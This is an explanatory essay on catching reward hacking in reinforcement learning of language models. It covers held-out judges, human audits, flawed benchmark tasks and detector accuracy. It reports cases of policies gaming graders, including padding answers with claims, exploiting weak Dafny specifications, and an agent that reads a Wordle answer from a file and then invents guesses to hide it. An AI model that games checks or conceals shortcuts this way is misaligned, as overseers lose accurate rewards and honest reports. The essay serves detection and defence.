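A grader that passes every replay and anchor check can still be almost entirely wrong about the responses that the policy writes now. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) gives a small example in which a language model had to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Every prompt included a hint with the correct final pair and an incorrect beginning, and the model had already trained on examples that copied the hint. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's responses to test prompts, although only 2.2% were correct.

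The rewards in that run would have been the same if every accepted response had been right. Moya and colleagues prove that no monitor can reliably detect accepted errors from the training record alone. Detecting them requires evidence from outside the training reward, such as a second grader, tests not used in training, or human readers.

### Training reward against a held-out score

A team can score each checkpoint's responses with both the training grader and a held-out grader. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this every 20 steps while training Qwen3-8B on medical questions. GPT-4o-mini supplied the rewards, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which cost about 20 times as much, was the held-out judge. Both scored the policy's answers to HealthBench-Hard, a set of 1,000 medical prompts with physician-written rubrics.

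The training judge's score and the held-out score both rose until about step 240, which is good evidence of real improvement. The held-out score then fell from its peak of 31.2% to about 28%, while the training judge's score rose to 72%. On science questions, the held-out score fell by 21.5 points from its peak near step 200. When the held-out score falls while the training judge's score keeps rising, the team should stop training and go back to a checkpoint near the held-out peak.

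The size of the gap between the judges' scores means little by itself, since they were already 29 points apart while the policy was improving, perhaps because one judge is more lenient. But a constant difference in leniency can't make one score fall while the other rises. The held-out judge could still become less accurate as the responses change, so Yang and colleagues also examined how the responses had changed and which criteria only the training judge had credited. Both checks suggested that the policy was producing template-like answers that easily earned credit from the training judge.

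The held-out score can also show whether a remedy works. Yang and colleagues tried leaving out a random part of each rubric at every step, using the same remaining criteria for all responses in a group. In the science runs, leaving out about half of the criteria raised the average held-out score late in training from 50.4% to 57.4%. The training reward, computed with the full rubric, was almost the same without the remedy (94.8%) as with it (95.7%).

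Sometimes the training reward rises while the held-out score levels off. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, saw this when GPT-4o-mini was the training judge and three stronger models graded the same responses with the same rubrics. To see what the policy was still learning, they looked at the criteria that the training judge had started crediting since the previous checkpoint, 25 steps earlier. The share of these that all three stronger judges rejected grew from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. With a more accurate training judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend.

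In the medical run with the weaker judge, about two-thirds of the policy's late gains were probably false. A flat held-out score is therefore a reason to examine the newest gains before continuing, even if nothing seems to have got worse yet.

Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a warning sign that doesn't involve another judge. They had the policy write responses with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probable those responses were under the same policy without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy adopts the behaviour described in the rubric. In all four main runs, it was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the stronger judges' score peaked. The proof by Moya and colleagues doesn't rule out such a correlation, but it means a team can't count on one, so this measure can't replace an independent check.

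### Why several judges can miss the same fault

The three judges in Mahmoud and colleagues' panel came from different companies, but all graded with the training rubric, so they would all tend to overlook anything it left out. To test this, the researchers had the same judges compare the trained policy with the original model, both with and without the rubric.

In the medical run with the more accurate training judge, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when using the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. A policy could therefore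 raise its score by adding more claims, including false ones.

Judges with different rubrics can also share a weakness, since they may have learned from similar text. If three judges each miss a certain fault in 10% of responses, all three miss it in only 0.1% when their mistakes are independent, but in 10% when the same wording fools them all. Training can make that wording more common. The policies in Liu and colleagues' study, for example, learned tricks that also worked on a judge that wasn't used in the training run.

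*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) used two judges from different model families, neither of which saw the rubric. The paper reports about 12% disagreement between them in all eight runs and concludes that they score independently. That doesn't follow, because two judges can disagree about ordinary responses and still both overrate a confident tone. Human labels on a sample of responses would show whether the judges make the same mistakes.

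A held-out grader also loses some of its independence when the team uses its scores to choose a checkpoint. Scoring every 20 steps gives 30 checkpoints in a 600-step run. If all 30 are equally good and each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1 point, the highest score will be about 2 points too high on average. Scoring the chosen checkpoint on new prompts removes this upward bias. It doesn't help if the grader overrates the chosen checkpoint's style, because it will do so on new prompts too. The separate final evaluator recommended earlier for staged training helps with both problems.

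### Overfitting and reward hacking

Many teams test on held-out prompts but keep the same grader. In *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026), the judge that supplied the training rewards also scored responses to held-out prompts, and the average training reward and held-out score rose together. The paper reasonably takes this as evidence that the improvement wasn't confined to the training prompts. But a policy that had learned to exploit the judge could also do so on new prompts, and the paper acknowledges that it has no independent human or cross-judge measurements of the judge's reliability.

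*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) reports both overfitting and reward hacking in one run. Tan trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write programs in Dafny, a language for formal verification. A program earned a reward of 1 if it was proved and 0.1 if it compiled without a complete proof.

| | Training reward | Validation reward |
|---|---|---|
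| Before training | – | 0.022 |
| Step 430 | 0.595 | 0.581 |
| Step 500 | 0.752 | 0.539 |

By step 500, the policy had gone through the 618 training problems about 13 times and did much better on them than on the 265 validation problems. The same verifier scored both sets, so this gap suggests overfitting. The fall in validation reward is weaker evidence of overfitting. Tan evaluated the policy every five steps, so 0.581 is the best of about 100 results, and with 265 problems a difference of 0.04 could be due to chance.

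The gap couldn't have revealed reward hacking, because a program that exploits a weak specification gets full reward in either set. Tan found the hacking by reading logged responses to five validation problems. One specification required only that the result be at least zero, so the policy returned 0. Another included a helper function that already computed the answer, so the policy called it. Both programs met their specifications, so the verifier correctly accepted them. Tan's check for altered specifications didn't catch them because the policy hadn't altered any.

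To measure how often a verifier accepts wrong responses, a team needs a stricter check on the same responses, such as hidden tests for programs. Suppose a policy passes 90% of training problems and 80% of new ones, but only 50% of the new ones when hidden tests are added. The drop from 90% to 80% suggests overfitting. If the hidden tests are correct, the original tests wrongly accepted 30% of the programs written for the new problems. Some of these programs will contain accidental bugs rather than deliberate shortcuts, but training reinforces both.

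*EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking in programming tasks, gives some support for using hidden tests. Its reviewers found almost no hacks that passed every hidden test of an unambiguous problem. When a problem is ambiguous, hidden tests can reject a program based on a reasonable interpretation. Some hacks failed even the visible tests, so a team that examines only passing programs will miss attempts that might succeed later. The reviewers read only problems flagged by an automated method, so the number of hacks could be higher.

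When open-ended responses have no hidden tests, a second judge can regrade them under stricter instructions. *OPD Before RL* (2026) did this after policies started to claim that their own answers were correct or met the rubric. It used a phrase search to find these claims and had another model regrade the responses, with instructions not to give credit for the claims alone. After 600 steps of one run, all eight responses got full marks under the original rubric on 41.2% of prompts, so the scores no longer distinguished those responses. A phrase search is easy to run, but it misses claims in wording that nobody anticipated.

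### How many responses to audit

People who read responses can notice faults that nobody thought to include in a test or rubric. They should audit a random sample of the current policy's accepted responses to estimate how often the grader accepts wrong work. It is best to sample only one response per prompt, because responses to the same prompt often share a fault.

If the reviewers find no errors in n responses, the formula for replays in the previous section gives a 95% upper limit on the error rate of about 3/n. For 300 responses, the limit is about 1%, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. If they find three errors in 300, the best estimate is 1% and the upper limit is about 2.6%.

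Small audits are much less informative. A check of 50 verdicts in Plesner and colleagues' study, for example, found no errors, but the true error rate could still be as high as 5.8%, even if those verdicts were a random sample.

An audit of 300 responses can also miss a rare fault. If one in 1,000 accepted responses contains the fault, the audit has a 74% chance of missing it, and training could later make it common. Reviewers also make mistakes. If they overlook a third of the errors, a clean audit of 300 puts the upper limit on the error rate at 1.5% instead of 1%. The result applies only to the checkpoint that generated the responses, so the team has to repeat the audit as the policy changes.

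Auditing only the highest-scoring or most suspicious responses finds more faults than auditing the same number at random. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 accepted responses are wrong, and an automated detector flags 200 responses, including 60 of the wrong ones. Reading the flagged responses reveals 60 errors, while reading 200 random ones would reveal about two. But the error rate among flagged responses is 30%, far above the 1% rate among all accepted responses, and the detector misses the other 40 errors.

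A team can combine both approaches by also auditing a random sample of the unflagged responses. If the reviewers find one error in 300 of these, they can estimate about 33 errors among the 9,800 unflagged responses. Adding the 60 known errors gives 93, or 0.93%, which is close to the true rate. With only one error in the sample, that estimate is very uncertain.

Audit results can also improve the policy. Moya and colleagues used them to correct the training updates in their digit task. When they audited a random quarter of the accepted responses, the policy answered 95.2% of test prompts correctly, compared with 97.2% when they audited all of them. The task was simple and the labels were exact, so gains in real projects are likely to be smaller. Once a team trains on its audit labels, it needs a fresh sample to evaluate the result.

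### Auditing the tasks themselves

Sometimes the task itself is faulty, and changing the policy won't fix it. The 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified passed a 2024 review in which three experts examined each of 1,699 candidates. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reported a new audit of 138 of the 500 problems, all of which the model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one.

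At least 59.4% of the audited problems had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. That share doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI had chosen problems that a strong model often failed. If the other 362 problems were all sound, about 16% of the benchmark's 500 problems would be flawed. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, so their scores could be too high as well as too low.

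OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew its support after auditing that benchmark too. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* says the public set has 731 tasks, so about 220 of them are faulty if the same rate holds there. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes the faulty tasks as too strict, too vague or misleading. It adds that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

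*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports a separate audit of the full set, which classified 15% to 24% of the tasks as unsolvable. Some tests, for example, required class names that the problem description never mentioned. This estimate is lower than OpenAI's, but the two don't necessarily conflict, since a task can be misleading without being unsolvable.

Such tasks harm both evaluation and training. A policy that hasn't memorized the original fix will fail many of them, while one that has can pass. If only one response in a GRPO group happens to guess the required class name, training strongly reinforces that guess.

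The choice of sample affects which faults an audit can find. Problems that a strong model keeps failing are a good place to look for tests that are too strict. Tests that are too lenient are more likely to turn up among problems the model passes, especially if its solutions are unusually short. The specifications in Tan's Dafny run were too lenient.

Tan responded by having Claude Opus 4.5 rate a larger collection of Dafny tasks on difficulty, on how well the specification matched the description, and on how much it gave away. Of the 2,334 tasks, 1,149 passed the filter. In a new run on these tasks, validation reward peaked at 0.247 and ended at 0.097. The filter removed trivial tasks as well as faulty ones, so lower rewards were to be expected, and the comparison can't show how much of the first run's reward came from weak specifications.

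### How well detectors work

Nobody can read millions of responses, so researchers have built automated detectors to find likely reward hacking. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models as detectors on 5,021 examples from six public datasets. Each model read a task and a response and estimated the probability that the response was a hack. The table's accuracy and false alarm figures use a 50% threshold. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen hack gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen clean response, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

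| Detector | AUROC | Accuracy | Clean responses wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 0.962 | 93.1% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.960 | 93.4% | 2.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (one dataset missing) | 0.960 | 91.7% | 9.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.936 | 89.9% | 6.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.890 | 86.1% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.817 | 75.3% | 35.3% |

Among the detectors that covered all the data, the four best did worse than these averages on long attempts with tools, which matters for coding agents. On two datasets of such attempts, they were 10.7 to 15.9 points less accurate than on the other datasets, and the share of hacks they caught was about 25 to 28 points lower. Quan and colleagues note that the datasets also differ in their tasks and labels, so tool use may not be the only cause.

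When hacks are rare, even a detector with a low false-alarm rate can flag mostly clean responses. Suppose a detector catches 90% of hacks and wrongly flags 2.2% of clean responses. Among 10,000 responses with 100 hacks, it flags 90 hacks and 218 clean responses, so only 29% of the flagged responses are hacks. The total number of flags also gives a poor estimate of the number of hacks. If the false-alarm rate on the current policy's responses were 3% instead, the same 308 flags would imply about nine hacks, not 100. Detectors are therefore better for choosing which responses people should read than for measuring how often hacking occurs.

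*HACKTRACE* (2026) tests detectors that look for hacking while a model is still writing code. On tasks where the model could edit the tests, three versions had AUROCs between 0.962 and 0.981. The version with the lowest overall AUROC did best on hacks that passed the tests, scoring 0.953 compared with 0.906 and 0.862 for the other two. This result matters more than the overall AUROC because training reinforces hacks that pass, but it rests on only 17 cases and the uncertainty ranges overlap.

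A detector can also assess a whole run by looking for a pattern across many responses. In *Checking the Checkers*, researchers gave judges known biases and trained policies against those judges. An auditing agent flagged all six runs in which the policy had exploited the bias. This is encouraging, but six runs are too few to statistically rule out a true detection rate as low as 61%.

Reading a model's written reasoning sometimes helps, because the model may describe the shortcut it is taking. Quan and colleagues found that the benefit depends on the detector. When they removed the reasoning from the responses, Qwen Flash's AUROC fell from 0.977 to 0.950, but the AUROC of Qwen3.5-4B, a smaller detector, rose from 0.779 to 0.849. The reasoning may have hurt the smaller model's performance by giving it more text to process or by making the shortcut seem justified, but the comparison can't show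 which.

Reasoning can also be misleading. In one example from *RH-Detect*, an agent playing Wordle reads the answer from a file, then invents plausible guesses to hide what it did. If a team penalises a policy whenever a detector finds a hack in its reasoning, the policy can avoid the penalty by giving up the hack or by leaving it out of the reasoning. Because the detector's verdict would be part of the training reward, the team would need a separate way to check whether the hacking had stopped.
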